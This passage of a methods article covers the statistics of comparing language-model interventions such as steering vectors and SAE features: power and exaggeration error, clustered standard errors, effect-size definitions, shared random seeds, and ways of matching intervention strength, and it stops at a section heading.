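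Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more as arms are added. Five interventions make ten pairs, and if none of them differed, tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce an average of one false positive for every two such studies. Fan, who compared steering with a writing task, corrected for all 39 comparisons in each experiment, which raised one *p*-value from 0.0056 to 0.067. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one model to all arms at once, treating questions as random effects. For two arms, this reproduces Miller's paired formulas.

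### Why small audits exaggerate

Suppose A's true lead is 7 points, as in the 200-cell example, but an auditor reads only 20 separately drawn outputs from each arm. The standard error is then 15.5 points, and a gap must exceed about 30 points to be significant. Any significant lead the auditor reports for A must therefore be at least four times the true lead.

Statisticians call this an exaggeration error, or *type M* error (M for magnitude). The unpaired estimate is unbiased over all possible audits, but the significant ones are a filtered sample. They contain only the audits in which chance added a lot to the true gap, or reversed it. The table uses the usual bell-curve approximation:

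| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 outputs per arm, unpaired | 15.5 | 30.5 | 7% |
| 200 outputs per arm, unpaired | 4.9 | 9.6 | 30% |
| 200 matched cells | 2.9 | 5.6 | 68% |

With 20 outputs per arm, the significant leads for A would average about 37 points, more than five times the true lead. About one in nine significant results would favour B, the worse method. With 200 matched cells, the significance threshold is below 7 points, so an estimate can be significant without exaggerating A's lead.

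*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows the same pattern in natural language processing research. Smaller samples produced fewer significant differences, but the significant ones exaggerated the true difference more. The paper also presents evidence that experiments in the field are commonly too small to detect realistic effects.

Even with pairing, a very small audit is unlikely to detect a small effect. Twenty matched cells like those in the example would contain three or four disagreements on average, and the exact McNemar test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach significance. A small paired audit can still detect a large effect. In the Italian ablation study, Davide and Collovà's annotators found 11 corrections among 25 prompts in one arm and none in the other, which gives a *p*-value of 0.001.

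In the story-steering experiment's matched pilot with 30 seeds, steering towards social events at the weaker of the two strengths above raised their share by 12.3 points, which was significant. With 100 seeds, the increase was 5.9 points and not significant. The pilot's 30 seeds were among the 100, so if those stories came out the same both times, the other 70 showed an average increase of only about 3 points. An increase had to exceed roughly 10 points to be significant in the pilot, so if the true effect was 5.9 points, any significant estimate there would have overstated it. At four times that steering strength, the estimated increase grew from 12.8 points in the pilot to 17.1 with 100 seeds.

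A researcher can calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, Miller's formula requires about 7.85 × *V* / *δ*² cells, where *V* is the variance of the within-cell difference and *δ* is the true gap. A 7-point gap with *V* = 0.1651 needs about 265 matched cells. Without pairing, *V* is 0.4831 and each arm needs about 774 outputs. (Miller's own illustration arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point gap, using a variance of 1/9. The scores he describes, spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, have a variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727.)

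### Strengths and seeds within a prompt

These standard errors all assume the cells are independent. Researchers often reach 200 cells by running 20 prompts at several strengths and seeds, and cells that share a prompt tend to give similar differences. Pairing removes the difficulty a prompt poses for both arms, but not one method's tendency to do unusually well on that prompt at every strength.

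If each prompt supplies *m* cells, and the differences in any two of them correlate at *r*, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what the simple formula gives. With 10 cells per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7. In the 200-cell example, the paired standard error would rise from 2.9 to 5.5 points, and the interval would run from −3.8 to 17.8. Running more seeds on the same 20 prompts could not bring the standard error below 5.0 points. Using 40 prompts with 5 cells each would reduce it to 4.3 without any extra outputs.

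The correction can be large in practice. Miller calculated it for the scores of Anthropic's models on three tests:

| Test | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (each question in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Dreadnought, one of the invented models, led by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has the same 250 questions in ten languages, or 2,500 items. Treating the items as independent gives a paired interval of about 0.7 to 4.7, so the lead appears statistically significant. Allowing for the repeated questions widens the interval to −0.7 to 6.1, which includes zero.

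To calculate a clustered standard error for a paired comparison, the researcher subtracts the mean difference from each cell's difference, sums the results within each prompt, squares each prompt's sum, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that total, divided by the number of cells. A bootstrap can estimate the same standard error by resampling whole prompts, each with all its strengths, seeds and arms. In a sign-flip test, all of a prompt's differences must flip together.

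*CascadeLedger* (2026) follows this approach when it compares policies for routing queries between models, pairing outputs by query and seed but clustering them by query. Fan resampled whole personas to get an interval of 2.5 to 2.8 for the steering strength that matched the writing task. McNemar's test does not itself account for clusters, which is a concern when the units are words, as in *MameLoshnLM*, because words from one sentence may be easy or hard together.

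A bootstrap over very few clusters is unreliable. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) reports a paired advantage with a nominal 95 per cent interval of 0.628 to 0.784, but warns that the interval is based on only five clusters and that its true coverage is uncertain. A two-sided sign-flip test on five clusters could not reach the 5 per cent level.

The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Every story in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* came from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the researchers could resample only seeds. Their intervals show how much the result might change with another 100 stories from that prompt, but not with a different prompt.

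### Two meanings of "effect size"

Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation so that they can compare results on different scales. With paired data there are two obvious choices. *Cohen's d* divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the scores. *Cohen's d*<sub>z</sub> divides it by the standard deviation of the within-cell differences, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. If both arms have a standard deviation of *s*, the differences have a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *ρ*)), so

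*d*<sub>z</sub> = *d* / √(2(1 − *ρ*))

The two figures are equal when the correlation is 0.5. At 0.9, *d*<sub>z</sub> is about 2.2 times as large as the other figure. By Cohen's widely used labels, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so an effect of 0.36 on the first scale would be about 0.8, or large, on the second.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an example with ten people who recognise words faster after seeing a related word. The average gain is 17 milliseconds. The reaction times have standard deviations of 52.2 and 57.2 milliseconds in the two conditions, but the gains have a standard deviation of only 17.7, because slow readers are slow in both. Dividing the average gain by the average standard deviation of the reaction times gives a *d* of 0.31, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the gains gives a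 *d*<sub>z</sub> of 0.96.

When the correlation between paired scores is low, *d*<sub>z</sub> is smaller than *d* and can hide a difference between experiments. For the gap between the weakest steering and the writing task, Fan reports a *d*<sub>z</sub> with a magnitude of 0.85 for gratitude and 0.76 for lack of control. These look similar, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.32 for gratitude and 0.63 for lack of control. Calculated from the published averages and standard errors, *d* is about 1.0 for gratitude and 0.7 for lack of control.

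The value of *d*<sub>z</sub> also depends on how many outputs the researcher averages in each cell. Suppose one intervention scores half a point higher than another on a 10-point scale, the true difference varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1, and token sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each output. With one output per arm in each cell, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 0.5/√(1 + 8) = 0.17. With eight, it is 0.5/√(1 + 1) = 0.35, about twice as large, although the difference between the interventions is still half a point.

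*d*<sub>z</sub> is still the right figure for planning a matched experiment, because the number of cells needed is about 7.85 / *d*<sub>z</sub>². But comparing it with *d* from another paper can mislead. If a matched study with a correlation of 0.9 reports *d*<sub>z</sub> and an unpaired study reports *d*, the matched study's method will seem more than twice as effective even if both methods move the scores by the same amount.

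*Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, a 2026 study of word–colour associations, compares its results with earlier experiments and reports *d*<sub>z</sub> alongside a version of *d* wherever the published numbers allow. A reader can recover *d*<sub>z</sub> from a paired *t*-statistic by dividing it by √*n*, but needs the standard deviations of the scores to calculate *d*. Readers can calculate either one if a paper gives the difference in its original units, both arms' standard deviations and the correlation between the arms' scores.

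## Using the same random seed in every arm

Even when both arms use the same prompts, one can get luckier token draws than the other. Giving both arms the same random numbers can remove some of this luck. This technique is known in simulation work as *common random numbers*. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* and called it *coupled generation*. In practice, it usually means setting the same seed in both arms, but two runs with the same seed can still use different numbers for the same purpose. Using the same seed across prompts as well causes a separate problem.

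### The Gumbel-max method

The code that picks each token from the model's vocabulary, weighted by probability, is the *sampler*. With the *Gumbel-max* method, it works in three steps:

1. For each token, draw a number *u* evenly from between 0 and 1, and turn it into a noise value, −ln(−ln *u*). Values made this way follow the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add each token's noise value to the natural logarithm of its probability.
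3. Pick the token with the largest sum.

In the made-up example below, a model is about to write one of three words, and steering raises the probability of "wedding" from 0.1 to 0.4. The steered and unsteered runs use the same noise.

| Token | Noise | Unsteered probability | Unsteered sum | Steered probability | Steered sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.4 | 0.6 | **−0.11** | 0.4 | −0.52 |
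| sun | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| wedding | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.40 | 0.4 | **−0.02** |

The unsteered run picks "rain" and the steered run picks "wedding". If the noise for "wedding" had been 0.3, both runs would have picked "rain".

Over many draws, each run still picks tokens with exactly the probabilities its model assigned. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) describes an equivalent sampler that draws an exponential random number for each token, divides the token's probability by it, and picks the token with the largest result. This is the same as picking the token with the smallest ratio of random number to probability, and that ratio behaves like a waiting time. If buses on three lines arrive at random at average rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 per minute, the first bus to arrive belongs to the first line 60 per cent of the time. The steered run has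 its own three rates, which don't change when another run uses the same random numbers. Sharing random numbers therefore changes only which outputs are paired.

In the example, the two runs pick the same word 70 per cent of the time with shared noise and 34 per cent with separate noise. When the noise is shared, every disagreement is a switch to "wedding", because "rain" is still twice as likely as "sun" after steering. Separate noise can also produce "rain" in one run and "sun" in the other, even though steering did not change their relative likelihood.

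The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already works this way, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that coupling requires no extra computation. Both arms must have the same vocabulary, because each noise value is tied to a particular token. Two interventions on one model normally share a vocabulary, but models from different families often do not.

### How much noise it removes

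For a fixed prompt, let *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> be the two arms' scores when they share noise. Then:

variance of the difference with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2Cov(*R*<sub>A</sub>, *R*<sub>B</sub>)

This is the usual paired variance formula applied to sampling noise within a cell. Suppose an output scores 1 if the word is "wedding" and 0 otherwise, and the probability of "wedding" is 0.4 in one arm and 0.1 in the other. With separate noise, the variance of the difference is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.33. With shared noise, the difference is 1 in 30 per cent of draws and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Sharing noise therefore takes 36 per cent fewer draws to reach the same precision on that prompt.

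(Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the formula with a covariance taken over prompts as well as noise. That version overstates the benefit, because it includes differences in prompt difficulty, which matched prompts already cancel. Their charts show the covariance within each question, which is the relevant one.)

A shared seed has no effect under *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks its most likely token, because there is no sampling noise. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of generating a reply to the same prompt, and it uses common random numbers only when token generation is random. Greedy runs can still differ slightly because of the hardware. When Ali collected 48,000 greedy answers twice, 6 changed, and a shared seed would not have prevented that.

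Coupling also weakens once the texts diverge. If two runs pick the same token 99 per cent of the time while their texts are identical, they have a 37 per cent chance of remaining identical for 100 tokens and a 5 per cent chance for 300. After the first difference, each model is continuing a different text, so noise that favours a token may improve one reply but not the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces variance, but their proof covers only replies one token long and, in one of its two cases, only models that are similar enough.

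### The same seed can give different numbers

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but not what the program uses each number for. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic of two people. Without a vaccine, the first number determines whether person 1 catches the disease. She does, so the program uses the second number to set her incubation period and the third to determine whether person 2 is infected. With a vaccine, person 1 is protected and needs no incubation period, so the program uses the second number, rather than the third, for person 2. His result can change even though the vaccine had no effect on him. Even a placebo can change the results if the program uses a random number to determine whether it worked.

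Each scenario is still a valid simulation, and the average effect over many seeds is still correct. But the pairing fails, so the researcher may lose the gain in precision and can no longer say what the vaccine did for person 2 in a particular run.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend *event-keyed* random numbers. The program calculates each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", instead of taking the next number in a sequence. Person 2 then gets the same number whatever happens to person 1.

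The same fault can occur with language models. If a script uses one random number generator for a whole list of prompts and steering makes the first reply ten tokens longer, every later prompt gets different random numbers than it would without steering. vLLM, the software that Ali used to run the models, avoids this by giving each seeded request its own generator. A label made from the prompt, the repeat number and the token position would also work.

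Matching random numbers by token position is easy, but the positions stop corresponding when one reply gains a word. If the steered reply opens with an extra "Well," its 51st token corresponds to the other reply's 50th but shares a random number with the other reply's 51st. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a patient sees a different health worker in each scenario. They argue that no program can automatically choose whether to attach the random number to the appointment or to the patient–worker pair.

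### Savings on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters and on three compressed versions of the largest. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds. On college computer science questions, comparing the one- and three-billion-parameter models to within an error of about 0.034 took 40 per cent fewer samples with coupling. The reduction reached 75 per cent for the most similar models. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

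Large savings were not typical. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10 per cent of samples for about 40 per cent of pairs on the computer science questions, 61 per cent on school maths problems and 32 per cent on programming problems. The programming answers were the longest, which fits the idea that coupling weakens as texts diverge, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Researchers often run multiple-choice tests with greedy decoding, where coupling saves no samples.

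None of these comparisons involved steering or ablation. The closest one compares a model with its compressed version, since compression also makes small changes to a single model. Using the same seed might help about as much with a weak steering vector, but it would probably help much less with a strong one that changes the first sentence of every reply.

### What a win rate measures

Sharing noise does not change the expected difference between two arms' average scores, but it can change how often one arm's output beats the other's. Suppose each reply is either good or bad, and method A gives a good reply 40 per cent of the time and method B 50 per cent. With separate noise, A wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of comparisons and B wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. With shared noise and one-token replies, B gives the good reply whenever A does, so A never wins and B wins 10 per cent. B's margin is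 10 points either way, but sharing noise raises the share of ties from 50 to 90 per cent.

With three methods, the ranking can change. This is an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, with the average success rates added:

| Method | Good replies, prompt 1 | Good replies, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | **5.3%** |
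| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | **16.2%** | 3.0% |

Method 1 ranks last by win rate with separate noise and first with shared noise. The rankings disagree because a win rate counts a tie the same as a loss, so collecting more data would not resolve the disagreement. Subtracting losses from wins gives +0.75 points for method 1, 0 for method 3 and −0.75 for method 2 under both designs. Their average success rates follow the same order.

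That remedy is reliable only when replies have two levels of quality. Suppose two methods each produce replies of quality 1, 2 and 3 equally often. With separate noise, each method wins a third of comparisons. But if the shared noise paired the first method's 2 with the second's 1, 3 with 2, and 1 with 3, the first method would win two-thirds of comparisons despite being no better on average.

A win rate therefore depends on how the outputs are paired as well as on the two methods. With separate noise, the win rate is the chance that a fresh reply from one method beats a fresh reply from the other, which suits a user choosing between two independent replies. With shared noise, it is the chance that switching methods improves a reply while the random numbers stay fixed, and this chance can depend on the sampler. The two designs have different estimands, which is a better way to describe the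 difference than Corvelo Benz and colleagues' suggestion that an advantage measured with separate noise may not be genuine. A paper reporting a win rate should state which design it used.

Sharing noise across models made a modest difference in the experiment with real prompts. Six Llama models answered 500 questions from a public chatbot site with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o picked the better reply or declared a tie. With separate noise, the eight-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 per cent. With shared noise, their win rates were 36.7 and 35.6 per cent, and the original ranked first alone. Ties between these two models rose by 24 per cent, and the other four models kept their places.

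### When a seed controls more than token choice

Shared seeds can help much more when the seed also determines how a system trains. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) simulated an economy of 100 households in which a government learns its own tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Each version ran on the same 22 seeds. When the government's goal combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.027 to a fall of 0.052, while treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018. Matching the paired interval would take about 20 times as many independent runs.

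Across the goals and outcomes that Sharma lists, the correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards one of a few broad tax regimes, and adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The evidence comes from one simulator. A seed controls much less when it is used to sample from a finished language model, so the result is more relevant to interventions made during training.

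### One seed for every prompt

If a researcher sets the seed to 42 at the start of every request, the arms share noise, but so do the prompts. Ali measured the consequences by having Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times, with the same seed for every question within each pass. If the noise favoured the letter B at the step where the model gave its answer, it favoured B on every question answered at that step.

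The shares of A, B, C and D answers therefore varied widely from pass to pass. Their variance was 11.8 times as large as after shuffling each question's answers between passes, which breaks any link between questions. When every answer had its own seed, the ratio was 1.03. A letter's share in one pass would have a standard error about 3.4 times (√11.8) as large as with independent draws.

Counting correct answers did not reveal the problem. A pass that favoured B gained on questions where B was right and lost on the others, so the number correct varied no more than usual. Gains and losses may not cancel this way in a measure of meaning, because a judge looking for weddings counts the same concept on every prompt. As an extreme case, suppose 200 prompts all had the three-word probabilities above and shared one seed. Steering would appear to add a wedding to every reply or to none, although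 its true effect is 30 points. The differences would be identical across prompts, so the usual standard error would be zero. Ali's result comes from one run with single-letter answers, and the effect is probably weaker in long replies, but avoiding it has no downside.

### Assigning seeds and choosing how many

The seed should depend on the prompt and the repeat number, but not on the arm. For example, the steering vector, the SAE feature and the unmodified model all use the same seed for the second repeat of prompt 17, and share a different seed for the second repeat of prompt 18. Using the same seeds at every strength also makes the strengths easier to compare, provided the analysis keeps each prompt's cells together.

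Sharing a seed reduces the sampling noise in a comparison but rarely removes it, so researchers may also run several seeds per cell. If the true effect varies between prompts with variance *V*<sub>b</sub>, and sampling adds variance *V*<sub>s</sub> to each difference, then the average difference over *n* prompts with *k* seeds each has variance (*V*<sub>b</sub> + *V*<sub>s</sub>/*k*)/*n*. The table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points between prompts in the true effect, and on the sampling variances from the wedding example (0.33 with separate noise, 0.21 with shared noise).

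| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Noise | Outputs per arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | separate | 50 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 1 | shared | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 4 | separate | 200 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 4 | shared | 200 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 1 | shared | 200 | 3.5 |

For a fixed number of outputs, adding new prompts again reduces the error most. Running several seeds per prompt is a better use of compute when prompts are scarce, for example because an expert has to write each one, or when the researcher wants to know the effect in particular cells. Extra seeds also help when coupling can't, such as when a hosted model gives no control over the seed or when the replies are so long that the two texts soon have little in common.

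## What it means to apply two interventions at equal strength

A cell's description includes a strength setting, but two methods with the same setting can push a model by different amounts. In the notation *h* + *cv*, the size of the push depends on the length of *v* as well as on *c*. With *c* = 8, a vector of length 1 moves the activation by 8 units and a vector of length 5 moves it by 40. The longer vector may score higher only because it pushes harder, even if both arms used the same prompts, seeds and judge.

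The same coefficient can also be a much larger change in one model than in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that activations at the layer they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 10 units therefore amounts to 29 per cent of the average length in Llama but only 0.6 per cent in Qwen.

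Researchers also define the strength setting in different ways. Wu and colleagues multiplied it by the highest activation recorded for the concept's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead *clamped* SAE features, replacing their values with chosen ones. Clamping a feature to 100 adds 100 units of its direction where the feature was inactive, but only 40 where its value was already 60.

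### Four measures of strength

A researcher who wants two interventions to be equally strong can match:

- the coefficient, which is easy to match but is comparable only between vectors of the same length
- the length of the added vector, which is the size of the coefficient times the length of *v*
- the angle between the steered activation and the target direction
- the change in the model's output distribution, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

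KL divergence compares the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token with and without the intervention. If *p*(*t*) is the unmodified model's probability for token *t* and *q*(*t*) is the modified model's, then

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*t*) ln[*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier three-word example, steering changed the probabilities of "rain", "sun" and "wedding" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 = 0.23. KL measures how much the output changed, but not whether the change was the intended one. An intervention that swapped the original probabilities of "rain" and "sun" would score 0.21, nearly as much, without making "wedding" more likely.

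Prompts and weight edits have no coefficient or added vector, so comparing them with steering at equal strength requires measuring how much each one changes the output, for example with KL divergence. Each KL value covers only one next-token prediction, so for longer replies the researcher has to average over many positions.

The other measures can give conflicting results even in two dimensions. Suppose an activation is (0, 10), where the first number is the amount in the wedding direction and the second is the amount at right angles to it. One method adds a vector in the wedding direction, and the other rotates the activation towards that direction without changing its length.

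| Intervention | Steered activation | Length of the change | Angle to target | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 units | (10, 10) | 10 | 45° | 14.1 |
| Rotate by 45° | (7.1, 7.1) | 7.7 | 45° | 10 |
| Rotate by 60° | (8.7, 5) | 10 | 30° | 10 |

Adding 10 units matches the 45° rotation on angle but makes a larger change and leaves a longer activation. It matches the 60° rotation on the length of the change but turns the activation less far toward the target. If the model's tendency to mention weddings depends only on the angle, the two methods will have equal effects when matched on angle, and rotation will have a larger effect when they are matched on the length of the change.

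The same coefficient also gives different angles at different tokens. If the activation had started at length 20, adding the same 10 units would have left it 63° from the target instead of 45°.

### Different codes for the same activation

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses *code* to mean the list of values that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives to its features. Several codes can rebuild the same activation about equally well from the same dictionary, so two researchers who use different codes could disagree about what a group of features does. The disagreement might be about the features, or it might only reflect a difference in the strength of their interventions.

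The main experiment used pairs of sentences in which one calls for "is" and the other for "are". For a fixed group of six features in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers calculated how the code differed between the two sentences and added that difference to the model's activations on one of them. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other sentence's verb, in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

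A stress test compared the SAE's standard code with alternative codes. Each alternative rebuilt the activations about as accurately and added a vector of the same length at every token position, but that vector pointed as little as possible in the standard vector's direction. Although the interventions were matched on length, their effects differed by an average of 0.752 logits on the 478 inputs in the main analysis, enough to double the odds of one verb against the other.

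Zhang and colleagues then multiplied each alternative vector by a factor between 0 and 2, chosen to bring its KL divergence within about 1 per cent of the standard intervention's. The average gap fell to 0.028 logits, a difference of about 3 per cent in the odds. The number of inputs on which the two interventions led to different verbs fell from 77 to 8. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction of 0.724 logits is wide, from 0.324 to 1.124. But most of the original gap seems to have been a difference in strength that vector length did not capture.

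The matching procedure equalised the total change in the next-token distribution, but the vectors still pointed in different directions. It found no matching factor for 26 of the 504 inputs, which had started with an average gap of 1.975 logits. When these inputs are included at their closest attempt, the average gap across all 504 falls from 0.816 to 0.076 logits.

A more serious concern is circularity. The KL calculation includes the two verbs whose scores define the effect, so matching on KL partly matches the outcome itself. When the researchers left both verbs out of the calculation, the gap was 0.036 instead of 0.028 on the inputs that matched either way, so for this task the concern turns out to be minor. It mattered more in a test of "himself" against "herself" with a milder kind of alternative code, refitted to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible. There, matching KL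 without the two answer words succeeded on all 40 inputs but increased the average gap from 0.089 to 0.139. (Luo and colleagues avoid some of this problem in SteerCheck by matching KL on neutral prompts.)

Two interventions with equal KL can still have different effects. At the same very low KL, the verb-agreement features moved the preference by 0.730 logits, while a random group of features moved it by only 0.098.

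The multiplying factor was also chosen using the output on the same input being tested. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose one factor on separate sentences and applied it to 346 inputs, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of them. The 0.028 figure therefore means that the interventions mostly agree when the strength is adjusted for each input. A researcher who has to fix the strength in advance should expect larger differences.

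No measure of strength gave the closest agreement in every test. With refitted codes on 304 new inputs to a Llama model, matching the total length of the vectors left a gap of 0.181 logits, while matching KL left 0.021. The intervention matched on total length also failed to switch the verb in 11 of the 175 cases where the standard intervention had switched it, while the one matched on KL switched it in all 175. But on 24 of the "himself" and "herself" inputs, matching the length separately at each token left the smallest gap, 0.012 compared with 0.047 for KL.

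### Steering one feature or several

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared steering with a single SAE feature and with three features at once. They scaled each feature's direction to length 1, added the three together, and applied the same coefficient to the sum. This makes the joint push longer, because the length of the sum is

√(3 + 2 × the sum of the three pairwise cosines)

Three unit vectors at right angles add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. The Llama feature vectors were slightly aligned, with pairwise cosines that add up to 0.1, so their sum had a length of 1.79. At a coefficient of −10, which suppresses the features, the joint vector had a length of 17.9 and the single-feature vector had a length of 10.

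The researchers tested for damage on tasks unrelated to the features, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. A program counted an output as damaged if it was nearly empty or kept repeating a word or character. Joint steering damaged 5 of 24 outputs, and steering the single feature damaged none of 30. They then raised the single feature's coefficient to −17.9. In a similar comparison in Qwen, they amplified philosophy-related features and counted how many outputs on unrelated tasks contained philosophical vocabulary.

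| Model and outcome | Three features | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, damaged outputs | 20.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, outputs with philosophical words | 88.9% | 0% | 55.6% |

With length matched, the Llama counts are 5 damaged outputs out of 24 and 3 out of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Word variety also fell about equally, to 30 per cent of its normal level with three features and 27 per cent with one. Random vectors of the same length damaged none of 120 outputs, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. But there is little evidence here that suppressing three features has any special effect.

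Some of the contrast did survive. When the researchers amplified the Llama features instead of suppressing them, word variety fell to 42 per cent of normal with three features and 79 per cent with one at matched length, although the damage detector found nothing wrong in either arm. In Qwen, the gap in philosophical vocabulary shrank from 89 points to 33 but remained larger than sampling error would explain. (Word variety in both Qwen arms was below 40 per cent of normal, so the features added philosophical words to poor text and did not produce coherent philosophy.)

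### Angle and length do different jobs

If angle and length affect a model in different ways, matching only one of them leaves part of the intervention uncontrolled. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether they do, using seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a model's activations. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance.

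Aparin and Gaintseva next rotated activations to a fixed angle from the steering direction and varied only the final length. At the strongest setting, an angle of about 46°, making the activations 20 per cent longer than before steering reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Scores on the target concepts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. Aparin and Gaintseva speculate that a longer activation leaves more room for information unrelated to the concept.

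A comparison of vector addition and rotation gave a similar result. When both methods reached the same angle at every token, their activations had the same direction and differed only in length, as in the first two rows of the vector example. At large angles, rotation that preserved the original length raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered accuracy more on a general-knowledge test. A judge who scored only the concept might rate the methods equally, but addition would get the higher overall score if fluency were included.

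Matching the average angle is a weaker control than matching the angle at each token. Aparin and Gaintseva also compared two methods that preserved length and had the same average alignment with the target, and perplexity still differed greatly at high strengths. They attribute the difference to how each method spreads the rotation over tokens. These results all come from steering at one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through, so the balance between angle and length may differ at other layers.

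### Tuning each method separately

A developer choosing a steering method for a product has little reason to hold strength equal. If one method works best with a short vector and another with a long one, the developer will use each at its best setting, and making the vectors the same length would make at least one method perform worse. On this view, researchers should tune each method separately and compare the results.

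AXBENCH compares methods at each one's best strength. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated replies to ten instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose each method's strength and the other five to score the method at that strength. Prompting had no strength to tune, so they scored one reply per test instruction.

They also plotted how well the output expressed the concept against how well it followed the instruction, as strength increased. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. At the earlier layers, concept scores rose and then fell, so a comparison at a single shared strength could measure one method at its peak and another well past it. ReFT-r1, a steering vector that they trained to both detect and produce a concept, had the highest concept score at any given level of instruction-following, so its lead over the other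 steering methods doesn't depend on the choice of strength. If two methods' curves had crossed, the better method would have depended on how much loss of instruction-following a user was willing to accept.

These designs answer different questions:

| Design | Question |
|---|---|
| Equal vector length | For the same size of push, which direction has more effect? |
| Equal angle | Does it matter how an activation reaches a given alignment with the target? |
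| Equal KL | For the same overall change in output, which method changes the meaning more? |
| Each method at its best setting | Which method works better after tuning? |
| Whole curve | How much fluency does each method lose for a given effect? |

The table omits equal coefficients because comparing interventions this way has no clear meaning unless the vectors have similar lengths. Interpretability researchers want to know what a particular direction does, so they will usually want to match length, angle or KL. Supporting a claim that one method is more useful requires the tuned comparison or the curve.

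If the researcher tunes and tests on the same cells, the more heavily tuned method gains an unfair advantage, as it would if its best output were chosen from more attempts. Suppose a method has 14 equally good strengths, and chance gives each strength's average score a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 14 averages will be about 0.34 above the true score, on average. A rival with four such strengths will gain about 0.21, and one with a single setting will gain nothing. Adding more concepts doesn't help, because the error favours the same method every time. In AXBENCH, steering vectors made from a difference of averages beat SAE features by only 0.07 points on average (0.239 to 0.165), so an error this large could easily have changed the order.

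Scoring on separate instructions removes this error, but five instructions are a small sample for choosing a strength, so the choice will sometimes be wrong. A wrong choice lowers a method's score more if the score drops sharply away from its best strength. AXBENCH therefore measures how well a method works after tuning on five instructions, which may be worse than its best possible performance.

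### AXBENCH and the reply on sparse autoencoders

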